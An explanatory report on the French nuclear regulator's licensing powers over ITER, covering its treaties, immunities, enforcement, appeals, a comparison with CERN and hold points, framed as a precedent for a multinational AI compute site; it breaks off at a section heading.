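# The French nuclear regulator's licensing authority over ITER, and what it implies for a multinational AI compute site

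## ITER, its members and the French nuclear licensing system

ITER is an experimental fusion machine under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, beside the Cadarache nuclear research centre in southern France. It is a tokamak, a device in which magnets hold a plasma (a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons) inside a ring-shaped chamber, where hydrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. Seven members are building it through the ITER Organization, an international body that is also the site's licensed operator under French law. The French nuclear regulator can refuse to let the organization take certain steps. The regulator was the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) until the end of 2024 and is now the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR).

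Like most intergovernmental organisations, the ITER Organization has legal immunities, which keep any single member from pressuring it. But its founding treaty also binds it to French law on nuclear safety and licensing, a provision that the ITER Organization's *Status of Organization* describes as unique. The case therefore shows how much control a host country's safety regulator can have over a facility that several states share. The same question would arise at a multinational AI compute site, a large data centre for training or running AI models that several states own or use jointly and one of them hosts.

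### What ITER is for, and its main parts

The IAEA's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007), known as the ITER Agreement, gives the organisation the task of demonstrating "the scientific and technological feasibility of fusion energy for peaceful purposes". According to the ITER Organization, the project aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heat put into the plasma, for 400 to 600 seconds at a time. ITER will not generate electricity. The ITER Organization explains that equipment to turn the heat into steam and then into electricity would have raised the cost with little benefit to the experiment, because the machine has to run under a wide range of plasma conditions.

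The plasma will sit inside the vacuum vessel, a double-walled steel ring. The ITER Organization's *Vacuum Vessel* gives its size as 19.4 metres across and 11.4 metres high, and its weight as about 5,200 tonnes. Water between the walls carries heat away, and 44 openings give access for fuel, heating and instruments. The vessel is also the first barrier containing the radioactive material, so a flaw in its shape or welds concerns the nuclear regulator as much as the physicists.

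South Korea supplied four of the vessel's nine sectors and Europe the other five. According to the ITER newsletter, as relayed by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal in *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, workers first fit each sector with thermal shield panels and two magnet coils of about 310 tonnes each. A crane then lowers the resulting sector module, which weighs about 1,100 tonnes, into the pit. The last sector reached the site in October 2026. According to photo captions that the ITER Organization (2026) dated 19 October, six modules were in the pit and another was due at the end of November. Welders will eventually join the nine sectors into a closed ring. ASNR notes in its report on 2025 that assembly of the vessel may begin only with its authorisation.

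The ITER Organization describes the pit as a circular well, six storeys tall, inside a concrete wall up to 3.2 metres thick called the bioshield. The cryostat, a steel vacuum chamber nearly 30 metres wide and about as high, goes around the vessel and the superconducting magnets and keeps the magnets at the very low temperature they need. According to the ITER Organization's *Cryostat*, the cryostat's base and lower cylinder are already in the pit, and the upper cylinder and lid are in storage on the site.

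The building stands on a concrete slab 1.5 metres thick. The slab rests on 493 short pillars topped with flexible pads, which protect the building from the sideways jolts of an earthquake. According to the ITER Organization's *Extra support from below*, the load on the slab changes as the work goes on. Once the machine is complete, a concrete "crown" beneath it will pass its 23,000 tonnes outward to the bioshield, above a circle of 90 pillars. During assembly, a temporary central column on the slab and temporary radial beams between the column and the bioshield carry the installed parts instead. The column presses on the middle of the slab, where there is only one pillar, so in December 2021 engineers set 16 props with hydraulic jacks around that pillar, with a combined capacity of 8,000 tonnes.

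### Why a fusion machine counts as a nuclear installation

ITER was the first tokamak that French law classed as a large nuclear facility, according to IRSN (2018), the French public institute that assessed nuclear safety files for the regulator until the end of 2024. Some 250 tokamaks had been built worldwide by IRSN's count. IRSN attributed the classification to ITER's size and the amount of tritium on the site that comes with it.

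ITER will fuse tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is not radioactive. According to ASNR's *Livre blanc du Tritium* (2026), the plant is expected to hold a few kilograms of tritium at any time, most of it in the systems that fuel the machine and recover unburned fuel. Some will build up in the components that face the plasma. The ITER Organization has to buy all its tritium, although it plans to test mock-ups of the "breeding blankets" with which a future power plant would produce its own.

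The second hazard is activation. Each fusion of deuterium and tritium releases a fast neutron, and neutrons that strike the surrounding steel make some of its atoms radioactive. Parts of the machine will therefore become radioactive waste, and people will have to keep away from them during maintenance. The licence requires automated casks to carry activated components from the vessel to shielded rooms called hot cells.

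These risks differ from those of an ordinary nuclear power station. ITER has no chain reaction that could run out of control, and a total loss of electrical power stops the plasma. The operator mostly has to prevent radioactive material from escaping, for instance after a fire in the tritium building, an explosion of dust or hydrogen inside the vessel, or damage that leaves large holes in the vessel or cryostat. The design has two layers of containment, an inner one formed by the vessel and the tritium equipment and an outer one formed by the buildings' walls and ventilation. A detritiation system removes tritium from the air and gases. In a report on 2015, ASNR put the system's efficiency at 99 per cent in normal operation and 90 per cent in a fire.

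The main instrument of ITER's licence is the creation decree, *Décret no 2012-1248 du 9 novembre 2012* in the Journal officiel de la République française (2012), by which the French government authorised the ITER Organization to create the installation. The decree allows at most 4 kilograms of tritium on the site, of which about 1 kilogram may be in the vacuum vessel. It limits fusion power to 700 megawatts, above the 500-megawatt target, and the nominal electric current in the plasma to 15 million amperes.

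Another host country might have regulated ITER differently. The American Nuclear Society's *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* reports that British regulators treat fusion machines like any other use of radioactive materials outside the nuclear industry. France seems set to keep fusion in its stricter category. According to *Implementing the intrinsic safety of the fusion reactor*, from the CEA, the country's atomic energy commission, future fusion reactors are also expected to fall under it. By choosing a French site, the members also accepted rules developed for fission, whether or not they gave this much weight.

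### The members, the Council and the Director-General

ITER's members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), through which EU states cooperate on civil nuclear energy. Europe pays almost half the construction cost and the other six share the rest equally, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026). Each member contributes components as well as cash through its own "Domestic Agency", so the ITER Organization answers to the French regulator for parts that those agencies procured.

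The ITER Council governs the organisation. Each member sends up to four representatives, and the Council normally meets twice a year. It appoints the Director-General, sets the total budget, changes how costs are shared, admits new members and decides whether to waive the organisation's immunity. The Agreement requires unanimity for all of these decisions, so every member has a veto. The members try to settle most other matters, including the annual budget, by consensus. If they fail, they vote, with weights that reflect their contributions. Decisions on health, safety, licensing and the environment also need Euratom's agreement.

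The Director-General (Pietro Barabaschi in 2026) runs the organisation for a five-year term, which the Council may extend once. He prepares the budget and the schedule, directs the staff, and is personally responsible for safety and for obtaining the French permits. He and his staff may not take instructions from any government, but they must still obey French safety law. He therefore has to satisfy the regulator and also explain delays and costs to the seven members.

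The Agreement entered into force in October 2007 for 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five years, or fewer if France agrees, for shutting the machine down. ITER is scheduled to first operate with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Unless France accepts a shorter shutdown phase, the members will need an extension before ITER can do the experiments it is being built for. The Council can extend the Agreement by at most ten years, and only by unanimous vote. Since 2017 any party except Euratom has been able to give notice of withdrawal, but a party that leaves still owes its contribution to construction.

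Euratom has this special position because it, and not France, negotiated and signed the treaty. It also made undertakings to Japan in return for the role. A European Commission paper of 2006 lists them, including support for a Japanese nominee as Director-General and the transfer to Japanese suppliers of work worth about 10 per cent of the construction cost. The Agreement therefore names Euratom the "Host Party" and France the "Host State". As Host Party, Euratom must provide the project with land and services, and the ITER Organization records that the Commission gave this task to the CEA, which set up a dedicated agency for it. France has no vote of its own in the Council. It is also not a party to the Agreement, so it needed a separate treaty with the ITER Organization, the Headquarters Agreement of November 2007, to settle the organisation's privileges and immunities in France. France's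 most direct control over the project comes from its safety law.

### What the government decides and what the regulator decides

French law classes large nuclear facilities as "basic nuclear installations", or INB from the French initials. The category includes power reactors, fuel plants and waste stores, as well as less obvious sites such as Gammaster, a plant in Marseille that sterilises products with radiation from cobalt-60. ITER is INB no. 174. An INB has a legally responsible operator, which for ITER is the ITER Organization.

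The government authorizes the creation and dismantling of a nuclear installation by decree. The Prime Minister signed ITER's creation decree on 9 November 2012, three days after ASN delivered its opinion. The decree defines the installation, limits its tritium, power and current, and allows 25 years from publication for commissioning, which it defines as the first plasma made of deuterium alone. That deadline falls in November 2037. Final shutdown and dismantling will require another decree, as will the transfer of the site to the French operator that dismantles it.

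Between those two points, the regulator makes the decisions. It writes the detailed technical requirements, sends inspectors, and sets hold points, which are steps the operator may not take until the regulator has agreed. The decree itself requires the regulator's authorisation for several later steps, including the first delivery of tritium and the first plasma of deuterium and tritium. The decree limits plasma current to 15 million amperes, but the ITER Organization may exceed this if the regulator accepts a demonstration that the vessel can bear the mechanical stress. The decree has no such clause for the limits of 4 kilograms of tritium and 700 megawatts, so the government would presumably have to approve any increase in those.

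Five commissioners head the regulator. The President of the Republic appoints three of them, and the presidents of the Senate and the National Assembly appoint one each, according to ASN's *The commission*. They work full time for six years and cannot serve a second term. They may not take instructions from the government or anyone else. According to ASN, the other commissioners can end a colleague's term only by ruling the person unfit to continue or by accepting a resignation. The President of the Republic may also remove a commissioner for a serious breach of duty.

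This protects the commissioners' decisions but not the institution's structure, which Parliament can change by statute, as it did in 2024 when it approved the merger of ASN and IRSN. Before the merger, ASN took the decisions, while IRSN, a separate institute with its own research programmes, supplied much of the technical analysis. For ITER, IRSN had worked with the Canadian nuclear regulator on tritium, brought in a plasma physicist, and turned to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for calculations of how neutrons would activate the structure (IRSN, 2023). The merger created ASNR in January 2025 and put the analysts and decision-makers in one organisation.

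The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à l’organisation de la gouvernance de la sûreté* (2024), the compromise text that deputies and senators agreed in April 2024, left the commissioners in charge and let the sitting ones finish their terms. It was also meant to preserve some of the old separation between analysis and decision. When ASNR relies on its own experts, different people must be responsible for the expert assessment and for the decision or the proposal to the commissioners. ASNR must publish the experts' findings, normally at the same time as the decision they concern. But the text leaves the details of this separation to ASNR's internal rules, which ASNR writes and presents to the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. ASNR's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, told that office at an early hearing that Parliament's monitoring of the merger was a guarantee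 of ASNR's independence, according to the Assemblée nationale record.

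## How a treaty organisation came under French nuclear law

The seven members required the ITER Organization to comply with French safety law in the ITER Agreement. France and the organisation then agreed in the Headquarters Agreement how French officials would enforce that duty and what France may do if the organisation fails to comply.

### The duty in the ITER Agreement

In *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*, Grammatico-Vidal, then head legal adviser of the CEA's ITER agency, explains why the organisation's immunities matter most against its host. The members are legally equal, and a host that could use its own courts and officials against the organisation would dominate the others. In her account, this immunity is absolute unless the organisation expressly waives it, and no national law can provide otherwise. France therefore could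 not have imposed its nuclear law on ITER by statute alone.

The members agreed in article 14 of the ITER Agreement that the organisation must follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear materials, the environment, and the health and safety of workers and the public. It must also follow French rules against malicious acts such as sabotage and theft.

The word "licensing" probably matters most in this list. Without it, the organisation might have argued that it could judge for itself whether it met French safety standards and simply report that it did. Because it must observe licensing law, it must also ask for permission and wait for the answer. Grammatico-Vidal notes that the organisation became a nuclear operator under French law on the day it applied for its construction licence, and that the French nuclear safety act of 2006 then governed the installation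 from design to dismantling.

Article 12 of the ITER Agreement deals with the conflict between this duty and the organisation's immunities. Its third paragraph allows immunity to be waived case by case when it would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the organisation or its members. The Council must agree to each waiver unanimously, so if French safety law depended on waivers, any member could block its application. The fourth paragraph avoids this problem by providing that the immunities "shall not diminish or affect the duty" to comply with the laws that article 14 covers, so the duty applies at all times without a vote.

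The members cannot easily undo the arrangement. According to the text the IAEA published, an amendment needs a unanimous recommendation from the Council and then ratification by every party, including Euratom. Article 14 refers to the laws that apply, not to French law as it stood when the members signed in 2006, so ITER has to follow new rules as Parliament, the government and the regulator adopt them, and the other members have no say in these changes.

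The negotiators evidently expected French law to change, because they settled who would pay if it raised the cost of dismantling ITER. The organisation has to build up a fund for the dismantling, which France will carry out. Under the annex to the Headquarters Agreement, France covers any shortfall caused by changes in its own law on dismantling and radioactive waste, and the organisation covers any shortfall caused by changes in international standards, the design or the schedule. The agreement has no such rule for the much larger cost of building and running the machine. If France tightens its safety requirements during construction, the members pay for it through their contributions to the organisation.

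Outside the fields listed in article 14, the organisation follows its own rules and general international law, but French law still applies to other people on the site. Grammatico-Vidal stresses that the immunities belong to the organisation and its staff and do not make the land a separate legal territory. A welding contractor's employees, for instance, remain under ordinary French law even when they work inside the tokamak building.

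### What the Headquarters Agreement adds

Lawyers doubted whether Euratom's signature of the ITER Agreement could by itself bind France on immunities. French courts disregard immunities that have not properly entered French law, according to Grammatico-Vidal, so the organisation might have had no protection in its host country. The Headquarters Agreement solved this problem. Its main purpose was thus to protect ITER from French jurisdiction, but it also sets out France's enforcement powers. Parliament approved it in February 2008, and it took effect on 9 April 2008. The Journal officiel de la République française published it in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008).

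Article 4 gives the organisation immunity from jurisdiction, so French courts cannot try a case against it, and immunity from execution, so French authorities cannot enforce a judgment against its property. The narrow exceptions are cases in which the organisation has expressly waived its immunity, accidents and traffic offences involving its vehicles, certain arbitration awards, and deductions from a staff member's salary to pay a debt. Authorities may not requisition, confiscate, expropriate or sequester its property. The article's third paragraph also rules out "toute forme de contrainte administrative ou judiciaire provisoire" (any kind of provisional constraint by officials or courts), except for vehicle accidents and arbitration awards, and then only if the organisation waives its immunity.

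Read alone, that paragraph would rule out a safety order to stop work, because such an order is a provisional constraint imposed by officials. Article 16, headed "exception to the privileges and immunities", limits article 4 by repeating that the organisation, its Director-General and its staff must comply with French law in the fields of article 14. Article 17 adds a general duty to cooperate with the French authorities, including on licensing and environmental protection, and to prevent abuse of the immunities. The annex to the agreement, which has the same legal force as the main text, sets out how this cooperation works.

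The scope of the exception in article 16 is open to argument. On a broad reading, the organisation has no immunity in matters of nuclear safety, and France could treat ITER like any French operator. The article's heading supports this. On a narrow reading, the organisation must still obey the law, but France cannot sue it or seize its property when it disobeys, except where the agreement provides for enforcement. The wording of the article favours the narrow reading, because it preserves the duty to comply and does not mention courts or enforcement. Article 15 of the ITER Agreement also separates legal obligations from immunity, since it requires the organisation to compensate people for damage it causes but states that this does not waive immunity. And if article 16 had already restored all of France's ordinary powers, the negotiators would have had little reason to write a special enforcement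 procedure into the annex.

### From a disagreement to a suspension order

Enforcement usually begins with an inspection. Inspectors send their findings to the Director-General as observations or requests, and the organisation makes the required corrections and reports back. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 30 juillet 2026* (2026), a follow-up letter about how ITER handles deviations from its requirements, is a recent example of this correspondence. Most problems should be resolved at this stage.

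Under article 11 of the annex, France and the organisation hold regular meetings to make sure that the annex works. If they disagree about the conclusions of an inspection, or about the organisation's measures on workers' health and safety and public health, they must make every effort to resolve the matter in these meetings before turning to formal dispute settlement.

Article 12 of the annex gives France the power to act without the organisation's agreement. It applies to disagreements about a failure to respect article 14 of the ITER Agreement or the annex itself. The French authorities first notify the organisation of the corrective measures they consider necessary. If the two sides find no solution within a prescribed period, the authorities may take protective measures themselves or impose them on the organisation. In an emergency, these measures can include an order to suspend the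 operation of its installations. If there is a serious and imminent risk, the article's second paragraph allows the authorities to act at once, without the notice or the waiting period.

This procedure favours France in several ways. The authorities decide which corrective measures are necessary. The annex does not say how long the waiting period lasts or who sets it, so presumably they decide that too. They can order a suspension without the consent of the ITER Council or any member, and the text does not require them to wait until the organisation has exhausted its appeals. The phrase "any protective measure" is also broad enough to cover a halt to assembly work, although the article mentions only the suspension of "operation".

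The article allows protective measures, which are meant to contain a danger until someone resolves the underlying problem, so it is a poor basis for closing ITER permanently. The procedure also covers only the fields listed in article 14 and the matters in the annex, so France could not lawfully use it to force a change in the research programme or settle a contract dispute unless it could show a breach in one of those fields. The annex refers to "the French authorities" without naming the regulator. The regulator is the obvious body to act in a nuclear safety case, but the wording would also allow a minister or the prefect, the state's representative in the region, to act within their powers under French law.

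France is not known to have ordered a suspension under article 12. In its best-known intervention, in January 2022, the regulator withheld a permission that the organisation needed to start assembling the tokamak. World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* reported this as an order to postpone assembly, but the regulator's letter, ASN's *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022), answers a request that the organisation had made in February 2021 and cites the regulator's 2013 decision that set the hold point. The regulator did not have to use its emergency powers because the organisation was already obliged to wait.

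The lack of a known suspension order is weak evidence about how France would use the power. ITER has not yet produced a plasma, so there has been no operation to suspend, and the risks that would justify an emergency order will mostly begin when the tritium arrives. A disagreement that the two sides settled in their regular meetings would also leave little public record.

### Which French sanctions work against ITER

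When an ordinary nuclear operator breaks the rules, French law lets the authorities serve a formal notice with a deadline, make the operator deposit money to cover the necessary work, have the work done at its expense, suspend its activity, and impose fines or daily penalties. Some breaches are also criminal offences. It is unclear whether each of these measures would work against ITER, because nobody can seize the organisation's property or prosecute its staff.

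ITER's immunities limit the regulator's orders less than its other enforcement powers. A formal notice tells the operator what to correct and by when, much like the notification in article 12 of the annex, and ITER must comply because article 14 binds it to French safety law. The regulator can also order an operator to obtain critical analyses, expert assessments or checks from outside bodies at its own expense. ASN (2018) discussed the approval of these bodies in its opinion on a draft decree. Nothing in the Headquarters Agreement exempts ITER from such an order, but if it refused to pay the experts, France could not collect the money by force.

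Suspension remains possible because the annex expressly provides for it. The provision closely follows the ordinary French model. In French Business Law's translation of the public health code, *Article L1333-31* lets the regulator suspend smaller nuclear activities, such as the use of radioactive sources in hospitals or industry, as a precaution when people's safety is urgently at stake. At ITER, however, the power rests on the organisation's agreement with France, and in less urgent cases France must first give notice and allow time for a solution.

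Fines are much weaker. Whether the regulator's separate sanctions committee could lawfully fine ITER depends on whether article 16 is read broadly or narrowly, but this may not matter much in practice, because article 4 protects the organisation's bank accounts and other property. ITER would pay a fine only if it chose to, or if the Council unanimously waived immunity. The money would come from the members, with Europe paying the largest share, so the fine would hardly punish the managers who made the mistake. Article 12 of the annex also allows France to carry out urgent protective measures itself, but the agreement gives France no means of forcing the organisation to reimburse the cost.

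Personal liability is also weaker than at a French company. Staff have immunity from jurisdiction for what they do in their official functions, and they keep it after they leave. The Director-General and his principal deputy have the privileges of heads of diplomatic missions. A manager at ITER who ignored a safety rule would face a criminal court only after a waiver of immunity, which a French plant manager does not have. The agreements require a waiver when immunity would obstruct justice, but only if the Council finds that lifting it would not harm the interests of the organisation and its members. Contractors have no such protection, so a prosecutor investigating a fatal accident on the site could pursue a construction company and its managers.

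Refusing an authorisation is the simplest measure, because France does not have to collect or seize anything. The organisation may not take a step that the regulator has not permitted. If the Director-General went ahead anyway, he would openly break French law and breach the ITER Agreement, which makes him personally responsible for safety, and he would risk a suspension order. He would also still need the same regulator's approval for every later stage.

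The most drastic measure is permanent closure. Under the *Loi n° 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006* (2006), the nuclear safety act in force when ITER applied for its licence, the government could order the final shutdown and dismantling of a basic nuclear installation by decree, after hearing the regulator's opinion. Neither treaty expressly exempts ITER from such a decree, and article 14 seems to cover it. But closure would put France in conflict with the six other members and with Euratom, which undertook to host the project. Governments would settle that dispute among themselves, whatever its legal merits, and the regulator would only advise on closure.

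ITER's immunities leave France with most of its power to prevent violations but remove much of its power to punish them. This suits a regulator that works mainly by granting or refusing permission. It works less well when an operator files its paperwork on time but then does poor work, because ITER is largely shielded from the fines and prosecutions that a French company would risk.

### Appeal to the Conseil d'État and arbitration

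An operator can challenge a decision of the regulator before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which hears such cases directly. The operator normally has two months from receiving the decision to do so. The court reviews both the facts and the law, and can change or annul the decision. An appeal does not suspend the decision. To suspend it, the operator must apply separately to an urgent-applications judge and show both that the matter is urgent and that there is serious doubt about the decision's legality.

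ITER can use this route because its immunity protects it from lawsuits by others but does not stop it from suing. Both the ITER Agreement and the Headquarters Agreement give it the capacity to go to court. The regulator also addresses ITER as it would any licensee. In the decision that set the detailed requirements for the installation, ASN (2013) calls the ITER Organization "l'exploitant", the operator. Immunity also would not stop opponents of the project, such as a local association, from contesting ITER's creation decree, because they would be suing the French state, which has no immunity in its own courts.

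The Director-General represents the organisation in legal matters and could in principle appeal against the French regulator's decisions on his own initiative. If the Council wanted to instruct him to appeal, it would probably be deciding a question related to article 14, which requires Euratom's agreement, so the six other members could not force a lawsuit over Euratom's objection. Practical considerations also discourage an appeal, because it takes time, the contested decision usually stays in force, and the organisation will need further authorisations from the regulator while the case is pending.

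The Headquarters Agreement offers another route. Under article 19, if negotiation fails, either France or the organisation can take a dispute about the agreement's interpretation or application to arbitration, unless they decide otherwise. Because the agreement obliges ITER to follow French safety law, the organisation could argue that a dispute over a safety requirement is a dispute about how the agreement applies. Arbitrators might then have to consider a question that the Conseil d'État could also decide, and the agreement does not make clear which ruling would prevail.

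Arbitration under article 19 would also be slow to start, because the article specifies no court or institution and no rules for choosing arbitrators. The two sides are to meet and agree on the type of procedure, with a view to a quick solution. During a suspension, delay would hurt the organisation more than France, because the organisation's installations would stand idle. Its best chance of a quick reversal would therefore be to apply to the urgent-applications judge or to agree with the regulator on what it has to fix.

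The members have less recourse. Article 25 of the ITER Agreement covers disputes among the parties and between a party and the organisation. The two sides first consult, and if either asks, the chair of the Council mediates. The chair must hold a meeting within 30 days and finish within a further 60. After that, the dispute goes to arbitration or another procedure only if both sides agree. If India or the United States thought the French regulator was treating ITER unfairly, it could raise the matter with Euratom or the organisation, but the treaty gives it no claim against France, which is not a party.

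### CERN's different arrangement with France and Switzerland

The members could have given the host a weaker role. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, is also an international organisation with radiation risks and a site partly in France, and its immunities have the same purpose as ITER's. Forkel-Wirth (2016), a presentation on radiation protection at CERN, describes those immunities as a safeguard against direct influence by any single member state. But CERN's treaties do not require it to follow French nuclear law, and its accelerators do not count as basic nuclear installations, as Grammatico-Vidal points out.

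CERN's site near Geneva also crosses a border. Until 2010 it had separate agreements with France and Switzerland, so different rules applied to different parts of the same machines. Officials from CERN, the French regulator and the Swiss public health office drafted a single set of rules for the whole site, which CERN (2010) proposed to its Council that September. France and Switzerland signed the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2011) with CERN on 15 November 2010, and it entered into force on 16 September 2011. The signed text matches the draft in substance on approval, visits, suspension and disputes.

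CERN writes its own safety rules under this agreement. The French and Swiss authorities then certify in writing that the rules give guarantees equivalent to their national regulations. They must take account of CERN's operating needs and interests when they do so. The three sides meet at least twice a year, and CERN also submits its facilities' safety files for certification at these meetings. For a new facility, it provides a preliminary file at the design stage and a fuller one before start-up. However, the agreement has nothing like ITER's hold points, and no article expressly forbids CERN from starting a machine before the authorities have approved it.

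The French and Swiss authorities also check the site, in what the agreement calls "visits" rather than inspections. They propose dates and topics for the year, and all three parties agree on the programme. Extra visits are possible if circumstances require them. After each visit the authorities send a letter with observations and requests, and CERN has to respond. In *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), the French regulator, ASN, welcomed a formal framework for the host countries' monitoring that also recognised CERN's special nature as an international organisation.

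The two regimes differ most when something goes wrong. France may order a suspension at ITER, whereas Article 10 of the CERN safety agreement leaves France and Switzerland free to take appropriate measures for their own security, such as asking CERN to suspend its installations. The agreement does not exclude stronger measures, since it preserves the two states' rights under older treaties. They also have some practical leverage, because they issue the permits for importing and exporting radioactive materials and take CERN's radioactive waste. But the safety agreement itself gives neither state a clear power to stop an accelerator.

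CERN's agreement is more precise than ITER's about how to resolve disputes. The parties first try to settle the matter amicably, then bring it to the president of the CERN Council. If that fails, it goes to a single arbitrator under existing rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, so the parties do not have to devise a procedure during the dispute. Any party can leave the agreement with three years' notice, while ITER's Headquarters Agreement lasts as long as the ITER Agreement.

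CERN's arrangement shows that a treaty can give a host state a serious role in safety without giving it the power to stop work. ITER's members chose to give France that power when they accepted French licensing law. The comparison does not show that they gave away more than they needed to, because ITER will hold kilograms of tritium, and French law would probably not have allowed a comparable plant to operate under rules that its operator had written.

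The Institut Laue-Langevin runs a research reactor on French soil that France and Germany set up together in 1967 and that the United Kingdom later joined. Grammatico-Vidal describes the institute as a non-commercial partnership and not an international organisation. The reactor is a basic nuclear installation like ITER, but its operator lacks the legal status and immunities of an international body. Its foreign partners take part as shareholders would, and the French authorities can use their ordinary sanctions against the operator.

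## The licence and its hold points

ITER's licence consists mainly of the government's creation decree of November 2012 and a decision of November 2013, in which ASN set detailed requirements, including the hold points for construction. ASN has amended its decision twice, both times after the ITER Organization fell behind schedule. Only the government can amend the decree.

### From the application to the decree

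The ITER Organization first applied for a licence on 31 January 2008 and replaced its file on 25 March 2010. The new file was 6,000 pages long, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The organisation then updated it five times, last in April 2011, seven weeks before the public inquiry opened.

The public inquiry ran from 15 June to 4 August 2011, and its commission issued a favourable opinion on 9 September. The recitals of the creation decree, published in the Journal officiel de la République française, list the other opinions the government collected. These came from the state's environmental authority, the prefect, the European Commission and the local information commission, a forum in which local officials and associations follow the site.

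ASN examined the safety of the design during the same period. In a letter of November 2011, the ITER Organization committed to provide further studies and justifications, and in a letter of June 2012 ASN added its own requests. ASN later cited 31 of the commitments and 16 of the requests as grounds for its 2013 decision, and several hold points mainly require the organisation to answer them.

The ITER Organization received the draft decree from ASN on 29 July 2012, according to *One more step toward the final green light* by Alejaldre (2012), then ITER's deputy head for safety. The organisation sent its comments on 26 September. On 23 October the ecology ministry formally asked ASN for its opinion, and a week later ASN's commissioners heard a representative of the local information commission and then the ITER Organization.

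The commissioners gave a favourable opinion in ASN's *Avis n°2012-AV-0172 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 6 novembre 2012* (2012). Their one added concern was that the French operator that will eventually dismantle ITER should have a full part, from the design stage onwards, in technical and financial choices that affect dismantling. Prime Minister Jean-Marc Ayrault and the ecology minister, Delphine Batho, signed the decree on 9 November, and it appeared in the Journal officiel the next day.

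Some accounts wrongly credit ASN with this authorisation. World Nuclear News wrote in 2022 that ASN had authorised the construction of ITER ten years earlier, although its own 2012 report, *State blessing for ITER construction*, correctly named the Prime Minister. The mistake is easy to make because ASN ran the technical examination and passed the draft to the organisation. *A landmark decree authorizes ITER construction* (Motojima, 2012), written by the then Director-General for ITER's newsletter, also correctly attributed the decree to Ayrault, but gave its publication date as the date of signature.

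The decree also differs from the draft that ASN approved three days earlier. In the draft, the design, construction and operation of ITER "aim to limit" the consequences of five kinds of accident, such as a dust explosion in the vacuum vessel. In the published decree, they "limit" them. The draft also allowed ASN to withhold authorisation to start the installation until it had satisfactory proof that the detritiation system worked. The published decree requires the organisation to submit that proof before ASN gives its authorisation. Both changes made the text stricter for the operator, and they could not have come from ASN's opinion, because the commissioners had endorsed the earlier wording.

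### The 2013 decision and its design values

ASN set its detailed requirements in *Décision no 2013-DC-0379 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 12 novembre 2013* (2013). The decision contains 68 numbered requirements, INB 174-01 to INB 174-68. When the commissioners adopted it, ASN was still reviewing how ITER would withstand extreme events, as it had ordered after the 2011 Fukushima accident. They chose not to wait for the results because the ITER organisation was already designing and building the installation. ASN put the draft out for public comment for three weeks and received no comments.

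One of several requirements on what the machine must withstand concerns neutron fluence, the total neutron energy that reaches each square metre of the wall over the machine's life. ITER's design value is 0.3 megawatt-years per square metre, equivalent to one megawatt on each square metre for about 110 days. Damage and activation from neutrons accumulate, so this value acts as a lifetime limit on fusion experiments.

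The installation must also be able to run at 700 megawatts of fusion power for at least 100 seconds. The creation decree caps fusion power at the same 700 megawatts, but the 100 seconds are a design minimum and do not limit how long an experiment may last.

The design must also allow for 1,000 kilograms of dust in the vacuum vessel. The plasma wears away the surfaces that face it, leaving dust that can be radioactive and can explode if air or water enters the vessel. The organisation therefore needs ways to estimate how much dust has built up and to remove it.

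The vessel must withstand a plasma current of 17 million amperes and a pressure of 200 kilopascals, about twice atmospheric pressure. Both values include a safety margin. That current is 2 million amperes above the decree's nominal limit, and an automatic safety system must stop the plasma if the current reaches a set threshold below 17 million. A disc on the vessel's discharge line must open at 150 kilopascals to relieve the pressure before it reaches 200.

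### The steps that need the regulator's agreement

Most of the 68 requirements do not hold up the project. Some fix a feature of the design, and others require the organisation to send a document by a certain stage but not to wait for an answer. A smaller number set hold points, which the table below lists with the gates in the decree itself.

| Step | What the ITER Organization must provide | Outcome by October 2026 |
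|---|---|---|
| Pouring the concrete of the slab area that supports the tokamak (174-09) | Proof that the supports are strong enough, that the building's containment stays tight in combined accidents, and that no accident in the galleries could release both helium and radioactive material | ASN agreed on 10 July 2014 |
| Building the cell for the neutral beam injectors, which heat the plasma (174-08) | Proof that the cell contains radioactive material even after an explosion in the vessel, and that its outer wall shields the area outside | ASN agreed on 6 July 2016 |
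| Assembling tokamak equipment inside the cryostat (174-07) | At least a year ahead: studies of explosions, cracks, leaks and inspection methods for the vessel, a justification of the design of all safety equipment, studies of dust and flooding, an interim report on the test blanket modules, and a strategy for testing the detritiation system | ASN refused in January 2022; the organisation planned a new application in 2026 |
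| First hydrogen plasma (174-19) | A description of the planned operations, a risk analysis, a waste study and a list of radioactive sources; the organisation may go ahead if the regulator makes no comment within a year | Not reached |
| Hydrogen-helium phase (174-20) | Updates of the files for the first hydrogen plasma, estimates of workers' radiation doses, radiological zoning, the safety analysis of the tritium building's equipment, and a test programme for the detritiation system | Not reached |
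| Partial commissioning, for example to bring in tritium early (decree, article 3) | Two years ahead: test results for the detritiation system, its final design, and the full report on the test blanket modules | Not reached |
| Commissioning, meaning the first plasma of deuterium alone (decree, article 3) | The files for partial commissioning, if the organisation has not already sent them, and the detailed design of the casks that carry activated components | Not reached; the deadline is November 2037 |
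| First plasma of deuterium and tritium (decree, article 4) | An update of the relevant parts of the licence application | Not reached |
| Plasma current above 15 million amperes (decree, article 2) | A safety demonstration, in particular that the stresses in the vessel remain acceptable | Not reached |
| Using the tokamak building's overhead cranes after assembly (174-44) | The decision lists no documents | Not reached |

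The first hydrogen plasma is the only step that is permitted automatically if the regulator does not comment within the year. The rule is probably lighter because a plasma of ordinary hydrogen produces almost no fusion and hence very little radioactivity. The decision does not specify what happens if the regulator does comment, but the organisation would presumably have to satisfy the regulator before going ahead.

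### The releases of 2014 and 2016

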